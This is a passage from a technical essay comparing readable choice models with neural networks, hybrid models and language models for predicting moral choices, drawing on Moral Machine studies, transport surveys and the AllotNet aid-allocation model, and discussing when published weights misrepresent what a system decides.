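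Few surveys of moral choices have come close to these numbers. *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics* (Smeele, Chorus and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 277 studies collected up to April 2021. The health studies that used choice models had between 600 and 10,500 observations, so even the largest sample would support only 210 network weights. The machine-learning studies, most of them about transport and none about health, used up to a million observations. The review proposed using machine learning to discover what belongs in the choice model's formula, which is slow to specify by hand.

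The review also stated that the machine-learning literature had yet to explore the moral side of decisions, which was not quite true even then. In *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020) had trained networks on simulated participants in a moral survey and found that the networks outperformed a Bayesian statistical model when that model's assumptions did not match the population. A team of psychologists had also already carried out the review's main proposal on real choices.

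### A comparison on 15 million decisions

The Moral Machine is an online game that asks what an automated car should do when it must kill one of two groups. Researchers collected about 40 million decisions from people in more than 200 countries. The groups contain up to 20 types of character, such as a girl, a male doctor, a criminal or a dog. The car has to swerve to spare one of the groups, and pedestrians may be crossing legally, illegally or without a signal. These combinations produced millions of different dilemmas, so the dataset is far better for training a network than a survey with 30 tasks. However, it is less suited to a vehicle's goal function, because every outcome is a certain death and the players were self-selected visitors to the website.

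Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car threatened two groups of pedestrians. They compared three choice models with a network. The "utilitarian" model adds up a weight for each character in a group. The "deontological" one ignores who the characters are and has only two weights, for requiring the car to swerve and for crossing illegally. The hybrid combines them:

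v = Σ_i u_i l_i + Σ_m λ_m f_m

Here l_i is the number of characters of type i in the group, u_i is that type's weight, f_m records whether principle m applies, and λ_m is the principle's weight. The logit formula converts the values of the two groups into a probability.

The network received the same information, encoded as 42 inputs: 20 character counts for each side, the car's position and the crossing signal. It had three hidden layers of 32 units and 3,521 weights in total. Unlike the hybrid, it could assign different values to a girl on the left and a girl on the right. The researchers trained each model on about 80 percent of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest.

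| Model | Weights | Accuracy | Ranking score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 2 | 63.0% | 0.631 |
| Utilitarian | 20 | 71.9% | 0.779 |
| Hybrid | 22 | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| Hybrid with six added principles | 28 | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| Final choice model | 211 | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 3,521 | 76.8% | 0.833 |
| Table lookup | – | 80.4% | 0.890 |

(The numbers of weights for the last two choice models and the network are counts from the published descriptions. The table lookup predicts that everyone will give the most popular answer to each dilemma.)

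The network was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the hybrid, about a third of the 3.7 points gained by adding two moral principles to the utilitarian model. With small datasets, the network was less accurate than the choice models. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers on a slightly smaller part of the data, found that the network was more accurate only above about 100,000 choices. The rule of 50 choices per weight gives an estimate of 176,000, which is the right order of magnitude.

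The accuracy gap was only 1.2 points, but it came from dilemmas in which people clearly favoured one choice. In one dilemma from the earlier paper, a car must either hit a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally or swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. About 78 percent of people saved the woman. The network predicted 80 percent, while the choice model predicted 41 percent. The choice model's penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference between a woman and a cat, so a car that maximised the model's score would have killed the woman.

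Premise 6 looks most vulnerable here, because the readable model was almost as accurate as the neural network on average but still got some matters of life and death badly wrong.

### Correcting the choice model where it departs from the network

Agrawal and colleagues improved the choice model with a procedure they call scientific regret minimization. They looked for the model's largest disagreements with the network, rather than its largest errors in the data, which is the usual method. They reasoned that many of the largest errors in a huge dataset are noise that no model should reproduce.

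For example, in the dilemma where the hybrid model's prediction was furthest from the data, a car was heading for four people and could swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4 percent of 649 participants chose to kill the people. The hybrid predicted 11.5 percent and the network 16.8 percent. The researchers found 45 dilemmas of this kind, and in the other 44, between 11.3 and 25.5 percent chose to kill the people. With 649 answers, chance can't explain a difference this large, so a fault in the recorded data seems more likely. Whatever the cause, changing the model to fit that dilemma would have made it worse.

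The general argument takes two lines of algebra. Let f be the true pattern that a model should capture, g the choice model's prediction, and y the data, which equals f plus random noise with variance σ². The average squared difference between the data and the choice model is

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

If f̂ is the network's prediction, then comparing the choice model with the network gives

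E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + E[2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²]

The analyst wants to know the first term on the right. The network is the better guide to it when the network's own error, the last term, is smaller than the noise, σ². Nobody can observe f, so the researchers assumed that the network met this condition once it predicted better than the choice model. By that criterion, the procedure would not help with a dataset the size of Gros and colleagues', where a network would probably predict worse than the choice model.

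The procedure then runs in a loop:

1. Fit the choice model and the network to the same data.
2. List the dilemmas where their predictions differ most.
3. Look for something that these dilemmas have in common and express it as a new principle.
4. Add the principle to the choice model, fit it again and repeat.

In the first round, many of the largest disagreements involved choices between humans and animals, as with the woman and the cat, and another group involved choices between old and young people. The researchers added a principle for each, along with four for the other contrasts that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the game: more lives against fewer, men against women, fit people against large people, and high status against low. In the second round, they added principles for pregnant women and doctors and split the age principle into several parts. In the third and fourth,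 they made the principles depend on the crossing signal and on which group the car was heading for. By then the choice model was as accurate as the network.

The researchers also tested whether software could find these principles without the network. They used an automatic method that started with 1,562 features, including all the two- and three-way combinations of the inputs, and discarded those whose weights might be zero. The resulting model had 181 features and an accuracy of 75.8 percent, lower than that of the 28-weight model from the first round of the loop. A contrast such as humans against animals depends on all the characters at once, so combinations of two or three inputs can't express it.

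#### Three follow-up experiments

A search for patterns in a large dataset will turn up some that arose by chance, so Agrawal and colleagues ran preregistered experiments with 2,086 new participants to test three of the patterns they had found.

The first concerned criminals. The principle of saving humans over animals had made the model's predictions worse in dilemmas between criminals and animals, so the researchers suspected that people don't apply this principle to criminals. In the experiment, when the car was heading for a human who was crossing legally, 65 percent of participants saved a criminal over a dog, while 88 percent saved a homeless man over a dog. Participants were significantly less likely to save criminals than the other humans in all 18 comparisons.

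The second pattern was that people excuse children for crossing illegally, but less so when an adult is with them. In the original data, when a car was heading for a boy crossing illegally, 64 percent saved him rather than an old man. With an adult man added to each side, only 52 percent saved the boy's side. Some of Gros and colleagues' respondents similarly thought that responsibility counts for less when the person at risk is a child. The experiment found significant differences in three of the four cases where the researchers expected them, which they count as confirmation. But their results table shows the opposite direction, with 71 percent saving the boy's side when the adult was present and 64 percent when he was not. Either the columns are mislabeled or the experiment contradicted the original pattern, so the finding needs checking before anyone builds it into a goal function.

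The third experiment tested crossings with no signal. When the car was heading for someone participants valued less, they judged that person almost as harshly as someone crossing illegally. With a man in the car's path and a woman on the other side, 14 percent of participants saved the man when there was no signal, compared with an average of 25 percent across legal and illegal crossings. With the woman in the car's path, the no-signal result did not differ significantly from that average. All eight of the researchers' predictions for this experiment held.

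These results support the procedure as a way to discover how people judge, but they are not recommendations. A legislature might well decide that a car should never value a criminal's life less than other people's, and prejudices of this kind make up some of the accuracy gap. With the choice model, the legislature can remove the principle that criminals' lives count for less and see what else changes. A network trained on the same answers also contains the prejudice, but no one can remove it by deleting a term.

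#### Is the final model still readable?

Agrawal and colleagues call the final model entirely interpretable and publish all 211 of its weights, 22 from the hybrid model and nine for each of 21 contrasts. A man has a weight of 0.339, a dog 0.333 and an old man 0.271. To see that the model does not rank dogs above old men, a reader also has to find the bonus of 1.034 that it gives humans when the choice is between humans and animals. In a mixed group, where this bonus does not apply, an extra dog counts for about as much as an extra man unless another contrast applies.

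The individual weights are also less meaningful than they look. In all 21 contrasts, the first weight equals the second minus the third, apart from rounding. For humans against animals, 1.035 = 0.828 − (−0.207). Two more exact relations of this kind hold within every contrast, so at most 148 of the 211 numbers are independent. As with Gros and colleagues' published weights, many other sets would fit equally well, so a critic who objects to a particular weight may be objecting to a value the software happened to return.

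The study shows that a long, hand-built model matched a network on this dataset, and its builders had a network to guide them. It does not show that a simple model can always do so. The 28-weight model looks like the better choice for a goal function. It is only 0.8 points less accurate than the network, and its added principles address the most alarming mistakes, including the one about the woman and the cat. The other 183 weights add very little accuracy and a lot of reading.

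### A larger network gains little

Goel and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on Moral Machine choices and then examined its internal workings. It has about 104,000 weights, roughly 30 times as many as Agrawal and colleagues' network. The researchers trained it on about 3.7 million decisions, or 36 per weight, and tested it on 1.7 million dilemmas that were not in the training data. Its accuracy was 77.1 percent, close to the 76.8 percent of both the earlier network and the final choice model. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Goel and colleagues used a different part of the data and did not test a choice model on it. Changing the transformer's size made little difference, and the four versions they tried scored between 76.5 and 77.5 percent.

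The researchers also estimated how much each character's presence changed the network's choices on average across 20,000 artificial dilemmas. A pregnant woman in a group raised the probability that the network would save it by 12 percentage points, and a girl raised it by 9. A criminal lowered it by 10, an old woman by 6 and a homeless person by 4. These averages are easy to read, but they can hide the kind of pattern that Agrawal and colleagues found. For example, the average of −10 for criminals does not show whether the penalty is the same when the alternative is a dog.

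The network's agreement with a simple weighted sum, which gives each character one fixed weight, is more telling. The two agreed on 92.1 percent of dilemmas, while always guessing the more common answer would have produced only 77.7 percent agreement. A weighted sum could therefore do most of what the network does. The remaining 8 percent of dilemmas might be unimportant, or they might include the one with the woman and the cat.

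Swapping the two groups should exactly reverse the prediction, but the transformer's predictions did not always do so, so the researchers averaged them over both orders. A choice model with the same weights for both options and no constants has this symmetry automatically.

### Language models as predictors of moral choices

A language model could in principle work without the survey, because it was trained on a great deal of human writing about right and wrong. It can also take account of features missing from the list of attributes, such as a wheelchair.

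Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested how well language models predict people's choices between kidney patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The data came from 132 people who each judged 40 pairs. Without further training, four open models correctly predicted 54 to 58 percent of the choices, barely better than chance. The researchers then trained them on 30 answers from each person and tested them on the other ten. The best model reached 76.7 percent. An ordinary small neural network trained on the same 3,960 answers reached 76.6 percent, and a decision tree reached 77.6 percent.

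With three attributes, a language model with 14 billion weights did no better than a decision tree. The study did not report a plain logit, which would have been the natural comparison for a choice model. It also tested the models on the same people whose answers it had used for training, so it doesn't show how well any of them would predict a stranger's choices.

The untuned models matched people well where nearly everyone agrees but diverged from them on contested trade-offs, where a goal function is needed. Their answers also varied far less than people's. In a related set of 14 choices, 17 percent of human answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2 and 6 percent of the answers from eight language models. Asking one model many times therefore cannot replace asking many people. Training helped the models express indecision, but in more than 60 percent of the cases where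 they chose to flip a coin, the person had made a choice. The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may predict better.

Language models seem to come closer to average human preferences as they get larger, but slowly. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave Moral Machine dilemmas to 75 versions of language models and measured how strongly each of nine factors, such as age or legality, affected their choices. The distance between these nine effects and the human ones shrank by about 21 percent for every tenfold increase in model size. At that rate, a model would have to be about a thousand times as large to halve the distance. Models that reason at length before answering came closer to the human effects, especially among small models. But matching nine average effects is easier than predicting choices, since a model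 can match the averages and still mispredict every choice that departs from them.

Two other studies suggest that models that agree with people on simple cases may not combine moral considerations the way people do. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), 25 people judged which of two people was morally better, given what each had done. When one had done something very good and something bad, and the other had done two mildly good things, participants agreed with the language models' preferences about as often as expected by chance, though the sample was very small. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that most models closely follow the majority of human annotators in their final moral verdicts but select different moral grounds from people. A goal function that reaches the usual verdict on different grounds may disagree with people in an unusual situation.

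For now, the evidence gives little reason to prefer a language model to a neural network or a choice model when the attributes are already listed. Language models may be most useful for proposing attributes and interactions that survey designers have missed.

### What a fair comparison requires

Both kinds of model should get the same inputs. If a network receives the respondents' ages and the choice model does not, the gap measures the value of knowing people's ages. How the inputs are coded also matters. When Agrawal and colleagues gave the network their six added principles as extra inputs, it improved on small datasets but not on large ones, where it could already construct the principles on its own. The choice model should also be carefully developed, because a comparison with a hastily chosen weighted sum can understate what an interpretable model can do. The hybrid's improvement from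 75.6 to 76.8 percent shows how large that understatement can be.

The test should use people whose answers were not used in training. One person's answers resemble each other, and a flexible model can exploit that resemblance more easily than a rigid one. *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (2026) therefore keeps each person's answers together as a cluster. (Foundation models here are networks already trained on many other datasets.) Agrawal and colleagues and Goel and colleagues held back dilemmas but not people. This probably did little harm, because their models had no information about who was answering, but an analyst with a small survey should hold back both people and tasks.

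#### Estimating the noise ceiling

Interpreting accuracy also requires a noise ceiling, the best score any model could get given that people disagree. If 76 percent of people choose the injury over the fatality, a model that gives everyone the same prediction can be right at most 76 percent of the time on that task. The ceiling for a survey is the average majority share across its tasks.

The 80.4 percent for the table lookup is an estimate of this kind, but it is too high. The lookup is tested on the same answers it takes the majority from, so it is always right on a dilemma with only one answer. Even with ten answers and evenly divided opinion, the majority in the sample averages 62 percent by chance, while the true ceiling is 50 percent. The real ceiling for the Moral Machine data is therefore below 80.4 percent, and the network and the final choice model may be closer to it than they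 appear.

The published agreement statistic for Gros and colleagues' survey gives a rough range for the accuracy ceiling. If A and B were equally popular overall and opt-outs were spread evenly over the tasks, two people who both chose an option in the same task disagreed about 33 percent of the time. The average majority share would then be 79 percent if every task split people in the same proportion, or 67 percent if some tasks were unanimous and the rest split evenly. The ceiling must be between these figures. The choice models predicted 63.8 percent of choices correctly, so a perfect model could gain 3 to 15 percentage points. A better choice model might achieve much of that gain, but a network trained on 2,088 choices almost certainly would not.

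A network that learned each respondent's habits could exceed the 79 percent accuracy ceiling, but a vehicle would have no particular respondent's habits to apply.

#### Scoring the probabilities

Accuracy doesn't depend on how confident a model's predictions are. A model that gives the more popular option a probability of 51 percent has the same accuracy as one that gives it 95 percent. Alwosheel and colleagues note that choice modellers attach far more importance to the log-likelihood, which is higher when a model assigns higher probabilities to the choices people made. On the Moral Machine data, the hybrid gave the observed answers a geometric mean probability of 59 percent and the network gave them 61 percent, as calculated from the published fit statistics.

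Analysts should also check calibration. Across dilemmas where a well-calibrated model predicts that 70 percent of respondents will choose to swerve, about 70 percent do. Agrawal and colleagues' network was almost perfectly calibrated, with a slope of 1.003 where 1 is ideal. Calibration matters more for a goal function than for a forecast of survey answers, because a vehicle facing uncertain outcomes relies on the sizes of the scores, not only their order.

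The analyst should break the accuracy gap down by type of task, starting with tasks where most people agree and the readable model predicts the opposite. The same overall gap could arise because the network is better at predicting near ties or because it correctly predicts that people would save a woman instead of a cat.

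## Combining readable weights with a learned component

A hybrid model computes part of an outcome's score from readable weights and the rest with a learned component, usually a neural network. Choice modellers developed hybrids to predict travel and shopping more accurately while keeping trade-off ratios. In a goal function, a hybrid might let an engineer check the weights while the network captures patterns nobody thought to specify. Whether the weights still mean what they appear to mean depends on where the network enters the formula and how the analyst trains it.

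### Adding a network to the weighted sum

The simplest design, from Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2018), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*, adds a network's output to the usual sum:

V_k = Σ_j β_j x_jk + r_k(Q)

Here x_jk is attribute j of option k, β_j is its weight, and r_k(Q) is the network's output for that option, which depends on a separate set of variables, Q. Software estimates the weighted sum and the network together. This model is called L-MNL, and its essential rule is that no variable may enter both parts. If travel cost is in the sum and not in Q, an extra franc always changes the score by the weight on cost, regardless of the network's output.

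One hybrid choice model keeps readable weights for time, cost and frequency and gives all the other variables to a neural network. It was tested on Swissmetro, a Swiss survey in which travellers chose between a car, a train and a proposed high-speed underground line. On 1,802 held-out choices, its log-likelihood was −1,108, compared with −1,433 for a standard logit. A logit with all the same inputs as the hybrid reached −1,322, so about a third of the gain came from the extra information rather than the network.

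The readable weights also changed. Dividing the weight on time by the weight on cost gives 1.93 francs per minute in the standard logit and 1.06 in the hybrid. (These figures are calculated from the published weights because the paper's "value of time" column contains the inverse.) Sifringer and colleagues attribute the change to patterns that the standard logit misses. That is plausible, but nobody knows the true ratio for real travellers.

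Much of this gain would disappear in a moral choice experiment. Most of the network's inputs described the traveller or the trip, such as income, sex and who was paying, and these can make someone favour the train. In a moral experiment, options A and B differ only in their attributes, so a term that depends only on the respondent adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out.

The network would therefore need attributes of the outcome itself. For example, to let responsibility count for less when the person at risk is a child, an analyst could give the network responsibility and age and keep readable weights on the vehicle study's other four attributes. But two attributes with four levels each have only 16 combinations, so the analyst could print the network's entire output as a table, and an ordinary logit with interaction terms could produce the same one. L-MNL becomes useful when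 the network has too many inputs to tabulate, but nobody can read the network then.

*ResLogit* (2019), by Wong and Farooq, feeds the network the options' own weighted sums, S_1 to S_K:

V_k = S_k + g_k(S_1, …, S_K)

This addresses the flaw McFadden illustrated with the bicycles and the pony, because an option's final score can depend on what else is available. *Ordinal-ResLogit* (2022) classifies the model as interpretable because it retains the ordinary weighted sum. The model also preserves the trade-off ratio between two attributes of the same option, since both attributes enter the network only through that option's sum. For a goal function, though, the dependence on other options is a drawback, because an outcome no longer has a score of its own, and adding a manoeuvre the vehicle would never choose could change which of the others it picks.

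### Letting a network set the weights

Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, object that the two parts of L-MNL can only add up. If income is in the network, it cannot change how much a traveller cares about cost. Their model, TasteNet, has the network produce the weights instead:

V_k = Σ_j β_j(z) x_jk

The list z describes the person who is choosing. The analyst can force a weight to be negative, such as the weight on price, so that nobody in the model prefers to pay more. The analyst can also leave some weights outside the network as constants. Han and colleagues count a model as interpretable only if it gives credible answers to "what if" questions about particular people or groups, not just about the population average.

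With TasteNet, a reader can see all the weights for any given person but not how the network produced them. Trade-off ratios are no longer the same for everybody, and a vehicle has no particular respondent whose age and income it could enter into the network.

Averaging avoids this, because an average of weighted sums is also a weighted sum. A developer could train TasteNet on the survey respondents, calculate the average weights for the whole country's mix of ages and incomes, and publish them as one list. This would partly correct for an unrepresentative sample if the sample included enough people from each group. With Gros and colleagues' sample of mostly students, the weights for pensioners would be guesses. The average would also give extra influence to groups that answer more consistently, as it does with latent classes.

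### When the data cannot determine the weights

Suppose that each unit of harm lowers an outcome's score by 0.8 and each traffic violation lowers it by 0.4. If the learned part has enough information to work out how much harm an outcome involves, training can end with either of these models (the numbers are invented):

| | Weight on harm | Learned correction per unit of harm | Total effect of harm | Weight on a violation | Trade-off ratio from the weights |
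|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 2 |
| Model 2 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.75 |

Both models give every outcome the same score, so they fit the choices equally well and a vehicle would behave identically with either. But someone who reads model 1's weights will conclude that a unit of harm counts for as much as two violations, while a reader of model 2's will conclude that it counts for less than one. The weights are therefore not identifiable from these choices. More data of the same kind can't settle which list is right, and neither can a test on held-out choices, because both models make the same predictions there too.

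Sifringer and colleagues showed how badly it can distort the weights. They simulated 1,000 choices from known weights, plus an interaction between two variables that the analyst was supposed not to know about, and repeated this 100 times. They then compared several models on new choices:

| Model | Accuracy | Average error in a trade-off ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with the correct formula | 77% | 11% |
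| Logit without the interaction | 66% | 16% |
| L-MNL (separate inputs) | 76% | 11% |
| Hybrid whose two parts share all inputs | 75% | 460% |

The hybrid with shared inputs predicted almost as well as the correct formula, so you couldn't tell from its accuracy that its trade-off ratio was meaningless. The plain logit predicted much worse, but its ratio was nearly right.

Separate inputs can still cause problems if they are correlated, because the network can then partly reconstruct a variable it never received. In the simulations, L-MNL did about as well as the correct formula up to a correlation of 0.4 and better than the plain logits up to 0.8. Unlike researchers who observe real trips, designers of choice experiments decide which attribute levels appear together, so they can keep the correlations low.

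The size of the network also affects the readable weights. With 1,000 choices, they were stable when the network had 10 to 100 hidden units and drifted when it had many more. On a small Swiss travel survey of 1,376 answers, a hybrid with a detailed readable part predicted new choices well, but a version with most of its variables moved into the network overfitted and predicted poorly. Gros and colleagues' survey is not much larger, at 2,088 answers, so a hybrid for it would need to keep most of its attributes in the readable part.

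### Freezing the readable weights first

TabFM-Logit, the model in *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*, lets the learned part use every attribute but prevents it from changing the weights. It starts with a foundation model, which its developers trained on many artificial tables. Given a table of past choices, this network predicts the probability of each option in a new case. The score is

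V_k = Σ_j β*_j x_jk + g_k(q)

where q is the foundation model's list of probabilities and g is a small network that turns them into a correction for each option. Training has two stages:

1. Fit an ordinary multinomial logit, with the weights on cost and time forced to be negative and no correction.
2. Freeze those weights, β*, and train only g.

The researchers prove that this preserves the logit's trade-off ratios exactly. A small increase in attribute j changes the score by β*_j plus any change it causes through q. If the analyst holds q at its original value, the second part is zero, so the ratio between attributes j and i is β*_j / β*_i for any g. The same reasoning applies to gaps between levels, such as minor and severe injury.

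They also prove that joint training loses this property if q contains enough information to reconstruct cost. An opposite change in g can then cancel any change to the weight on cost, as in the example with harm. A small penalty on large weights does not solve the problem, because it selects one of the equivalent solutions for reasons unrelated to what people value.

When the researchers trained both parts jointly, the weight on cost shrank by a factor of 2.8 to 4.3 on two transport datasets, with individual runs ranging from 1.8 to 10. On Swissmetro, the implied value of an hour fell from 91.6 francs to between 66 and 74. On a third dataset, about wearable devices, the weight on cost roughly doubled. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose by up to 1.4 percentage points, so again it could not be used to detect the change. The shrinkage did not track how well q predicted cost, since q predicted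 cost best on the wearables data, where the weight grew. The researchers therefore treat the shrinkage as an illustration of their proof, which implies that the result depends on where training starts, not that the weight must shrink.

#### How much accuracy the correction adds

The most relevant test uses people who contributed nothing to the training data. The table shows the percentage of their choices that each model predicted correctly. Where there are two figures, they are for the foundation models Mitra and TabPFN. The London data were too large for TabPFN.

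| Model | Swissmetro | London trips | Wearable devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | 64.8 | 71.7 | 62.8 |
| Foundation model alone | 69.8 / 72.5 | 73.8 | 67.1 / 67.0 |
| TabFM-Logit | 70.5 / 71.6 | 73.2 | 66.1 / 66.4 |

TabFM-Logit gained between 1.5 and 6.8 percentage points over the logit and stayed within one point of the foundation model alone. On Swissmetro, the gains looked much larger (12.6 and 11.3 points) when the test set included other answers from people in the training data. Roughly half of that apparent gain came from training on the same respondents' other choices, which would not help a vehicle.

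A plain logit trained to imitate the foundation models had an accuracy within 0.3 points of the ordinary logit's, so the extra accuracy came from patterns that a weighted sum of those attributes can't express.

The correction made the predicted probabilities less reliable on Swissmetro. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 4.3 percentage points for the logit and 6.4 to 7.6 for TabFM-Logit, even after adjustment. The researchers traced this to the data used for the adjustment, which the foundation model had already seen, and the gap closed when they used fresh data. Developers of goal functions should make the same check.

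#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds only while q stays fixed. That suits an economist who wants to know how a price rise would affect demand with the rest of the prediction unchanged. But a vehicle in a new situation would send the new attributes to the foundation model and get a new q. When the researchers recalculated q after changing the inputs, the typical value of time differed from the logit's by 10 to 38 percent, depending on the dataset and the option. In one case, the hybrid predicted that raising the cost of driving would make driving slightly more popular, an error that came from the foundation model.

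So a manufacturer could truthfully publish a proof that a trauma counts for as much as two red lights, and the vehicle could still depart from that ratio when it faced those two outcomes. Because q describes all the available options together, an outcome's score also depends on the alternatives, as in ResLogit. TabFM-Logit is therefore better suited to predicting choices than to serving as a goal function.

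Freezing the weights also preserves any errors in them. The proof would guarantee that a two-stage hybrid built on Gros and colleagues' critical model keeps that model's absurd trade-off between bus lanes and deaths. The learned correction might override this trade-off in some decisions, but then the published weights would no longer describe what the vehicle does. An engineer therefore has to check the first-stage model before adding a learned correction to it.

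### What carries over to moral choices

The identifiability problem applies fully to moral choices because it is algebraic. It may even be harder to notice there, since nobody has an outside figure for how many red lights a trauma is worth. In a transport model, an analyst will suspect a mistake if an hour is valued at ten times the average wage.

The accuracy gains are a weaker guide. The wearables survey is the closest to a moral choice experiment, because its 728 respondents repeatedly chose between options that differed only in their listed features. Accuracy there rose by 3.3 to 3.6 points, but the foundation models also received each respondent's age, education and security habits. A fair test for a goal function would leave these out, which might make the gain smaller.

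Forcing a weight to be positive or negative works well for harm, since nobody wants more of it, but for the age of the person at risk it works only if the developer has already decided that age should matter and in which direction.

TabFM-Logit's performance with less data is encouraging for small moral surveys. When the researchers gave the foundation models only a tenth of the past Swissmetro choices, or about 900, TabFM-Logit still gained about 6 points over the logit, although the test again included people from the training data. A foundation model is already trained, so it may need far fewer answers than the 50 per weight that Alwosheel and colleagues recommend for an ordinary network.

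### AllotNet, a hybrid for humanitarian aid

Mark Nowak designed AllotNet for decisions about who should get aid first when there isn't enough for everyone. According to *AllotNet* (November 2026), it will learn from a survey in six languages in which people divide a limited budget between beneficiaries. The score of an option is

V = Σ_c π_c(z) Σ_j B_cj x_j + 0.3 r(x, z)

The x_j are 15 features of the option. Seven are ethical criteria, which Nowak is keeping secret until 2030 so that future participants don't learn how the survey scores their answers. The others include the beneficiary's group and similarity to the participant. The model has eight "experts", each a readable list of 15 weights, B_c. A small network, the gate, sets how much each expert counts based on information about the participant, z. This resembles a latent class model in which people's circumstances predict their class.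 The last term is the residual, another small network that can correct the score.

The residual receives all 15 features, so it could learn effects that the experts are meant to capture, as in the example with harm. Nowak discourages this in three ways. The formula multiplies the residual by 0.3, training leaves it switched off for the first two of six passes through the data, and the penalty on its weights is about 33 times as strong as that on the experts' weights. These measures favour solutions in which the readable weights capture the effect, but they don't guarantee it, unlike separate inputs or frozen weights.

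#### Sixteen checks on simulated people

Nobody knows the true weights behind real survey answers, so Nowak simulated a population with eight moral types and known weights. The simulated population took the survey 5.6 million times, and he trained the model on the resulting 98 million usable choices. The model passed all sixteen checks he had specified in advance. It ranked the seven criteria in the correct order and sorted the simulated people into their hidden types fairly well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also detected a planted bias towards people similar to oneself and located it in one of the eight experts.

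Seven of the sixteen checks concern other parts of the system, such as its predictions of how aid affects a household. Nowak also discloses that two of the checks on the moral part are weaker than their titles suggest. One was supposed to show that some sessions give better estimates than others, but it passed even though the difference was negligible.

The simulated people chose by adding up weighted features, as the experts do, so the residual had almost nothing to learn. The checks show that the software can recover weights when the readable part is already the right model. They can't show whether it could still recover them if real people departed from a weighted sum and the residual mattered, which is the situation a hybrid is meant to handle.

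AllotNet has not yet been trained on any real judgments. Before the study's launch, 12 people testing the survey gave 206 responses, but the study's rules exclude those responses. The real study should produce several thousand comparisons for each part of the sample. At 50 choices per weight, the residual's 2,353 weights alone would need about 118,000. Nowak accepts that several thousand comparisons are too few to estimate the residual and plans to compare AllotNet with a Bayesian mixed logit, which works better with small samples.

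### Does publishing only the readable part mislead people?

With the familiar weights of −1 for running a red light and −2 for causing a lasting trauma, a learned component could reverse the vehicle's choice. If it added 1.3 to the trauma's score when the pedestrian is elderly and partly at fault, the scores in that case would be −1 and −0.7, and the vehicle would cause the trauma. Anyone who had read only the published weights would expect it to run the red light.

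In such cases, readers can't tell when the readable weights are wrong, which is the defect Rudin finds in post hoc explanations. The weights can also mislead readers about what the developer considers important. Han and colleagues point out that the choice of variables for the readable part of L-MNL is arbitrary. A manufacturer could make its published list look admirable by including harm and legality and leaving social status to the network.

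Editing the readable weights is not enough to remove a bias if the learned component has the same inputs. AllotNet's operators can set the weights on beneficiary groups and on similarity to zero so that these biases don't affect decisions, but in the full model the learned residual would still receive those features and could still favour some groups.

The versions of AllotNet that Nowak has prepared for field use leave out the learned residual, so the moral score they compute is fully readable. This is attractive but risky. If training had ended with model 2 in the table above, removing the −0.5 correction would leave a machine that actually treated a unit of harm as less serious than a violation. A developer who drops the residual has to repeat every check on the remaining model and publish its accuracy.

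A readable moral score may also be only one step in a decision. AllotNet's planner looks for the aid packages that bring the greatest predicted improvement per dollar, where the predictions come from a network with 12,677 weights. In a simulation with 400,000 households, only 384 of the 1,000 households with the best moral scores received aid. *AllotNet* gives three examples:

| Household | Rank by moral score | Share of basic needs unmet | Monthly cost of basic needs | Received aid |
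|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 82% | $78.50 | Yes |
| B | 281 | 97% | $271.97 | No |
| C | 221,544 | 6% | $106.13 | Yes |

Household B missed out because its basic needs were expensive to meet. Large households cost more to help, and the planner gives no extra credit for helping more people. Someone who saw only the moral weights would not guess that the system prefers small families. Nowak says the readable weights explain who is judged to be in need but do not fully explain which aid plan follows.

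Publishing the readable part is still worthwhile, as long as the developer also reports how often the learned part changes the decision. A hybrid has an advantage here over a black box with an added explanation, because the developer can run the hybrid with and without the learned part and find every decision that changes.

### Reporting how many decisions the learned part changes

Suppose the readable part scores option A higher than option B by a gap of D. The learned part changes the decision only if it scores B higher than A by more than D. The developer can calculate both gaps for every pair of outcomes and report the share of pairs in which the learned part changes the decision.

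The gain in accuracy is only a lower limit on the share of predictions that the learned component changes, since each changed prediction can add at most one correct answer. If the component changes 12 percent of predictions, 9 percent from wrong to right and 3 percent from right to wrong, accuracy rises by only 6 points. TabFM-Logit's gains of 1.5 to 6.8 points mean that its correction changed at least that percentage of the predicted choices, and probably more.

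Six attributes with four levels each give about 8.4 million pairs of outcomes, so a computer can check all of them if each outcome has its own score. An overall percentage is not enough, however, because a change between two minor infractions matters much less than a change that costs a life. A useful report would contain:

- the share of decisions changed, overall and separately for pairs that involve a severe injury or a death;
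- how often survey respondents agreed with the full model, and how often with the readable part, when the two disagreed;
- the changed decisions in which the readable part had the strongest preference, described in plain language.

The pairs should also be weighted by how often a vehicle is likely to face them, if that can be estimated. The vehicle can record both scores for each manoeuvre, so that after an accident an investigator can see whether the learned part determined which manoeuvre the vehicle chose.

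A developer can also limit the learned part in advance. If the correction to any outcome's score must lie between −0.25 and 0.25, two corrections can differ by at most 0.5, so the learned part can't reverse any preference with a readable gap of more than 0.5. The gap between the red light and the trauma is 1, so the engineer's single comparison would again cover every situation. In the logit formula, a gap of 0.5 corresponds to 62 percent of people choosing the better option, so the learned part could reverse a preference only where the readable model predicts that people will be fairly divided.

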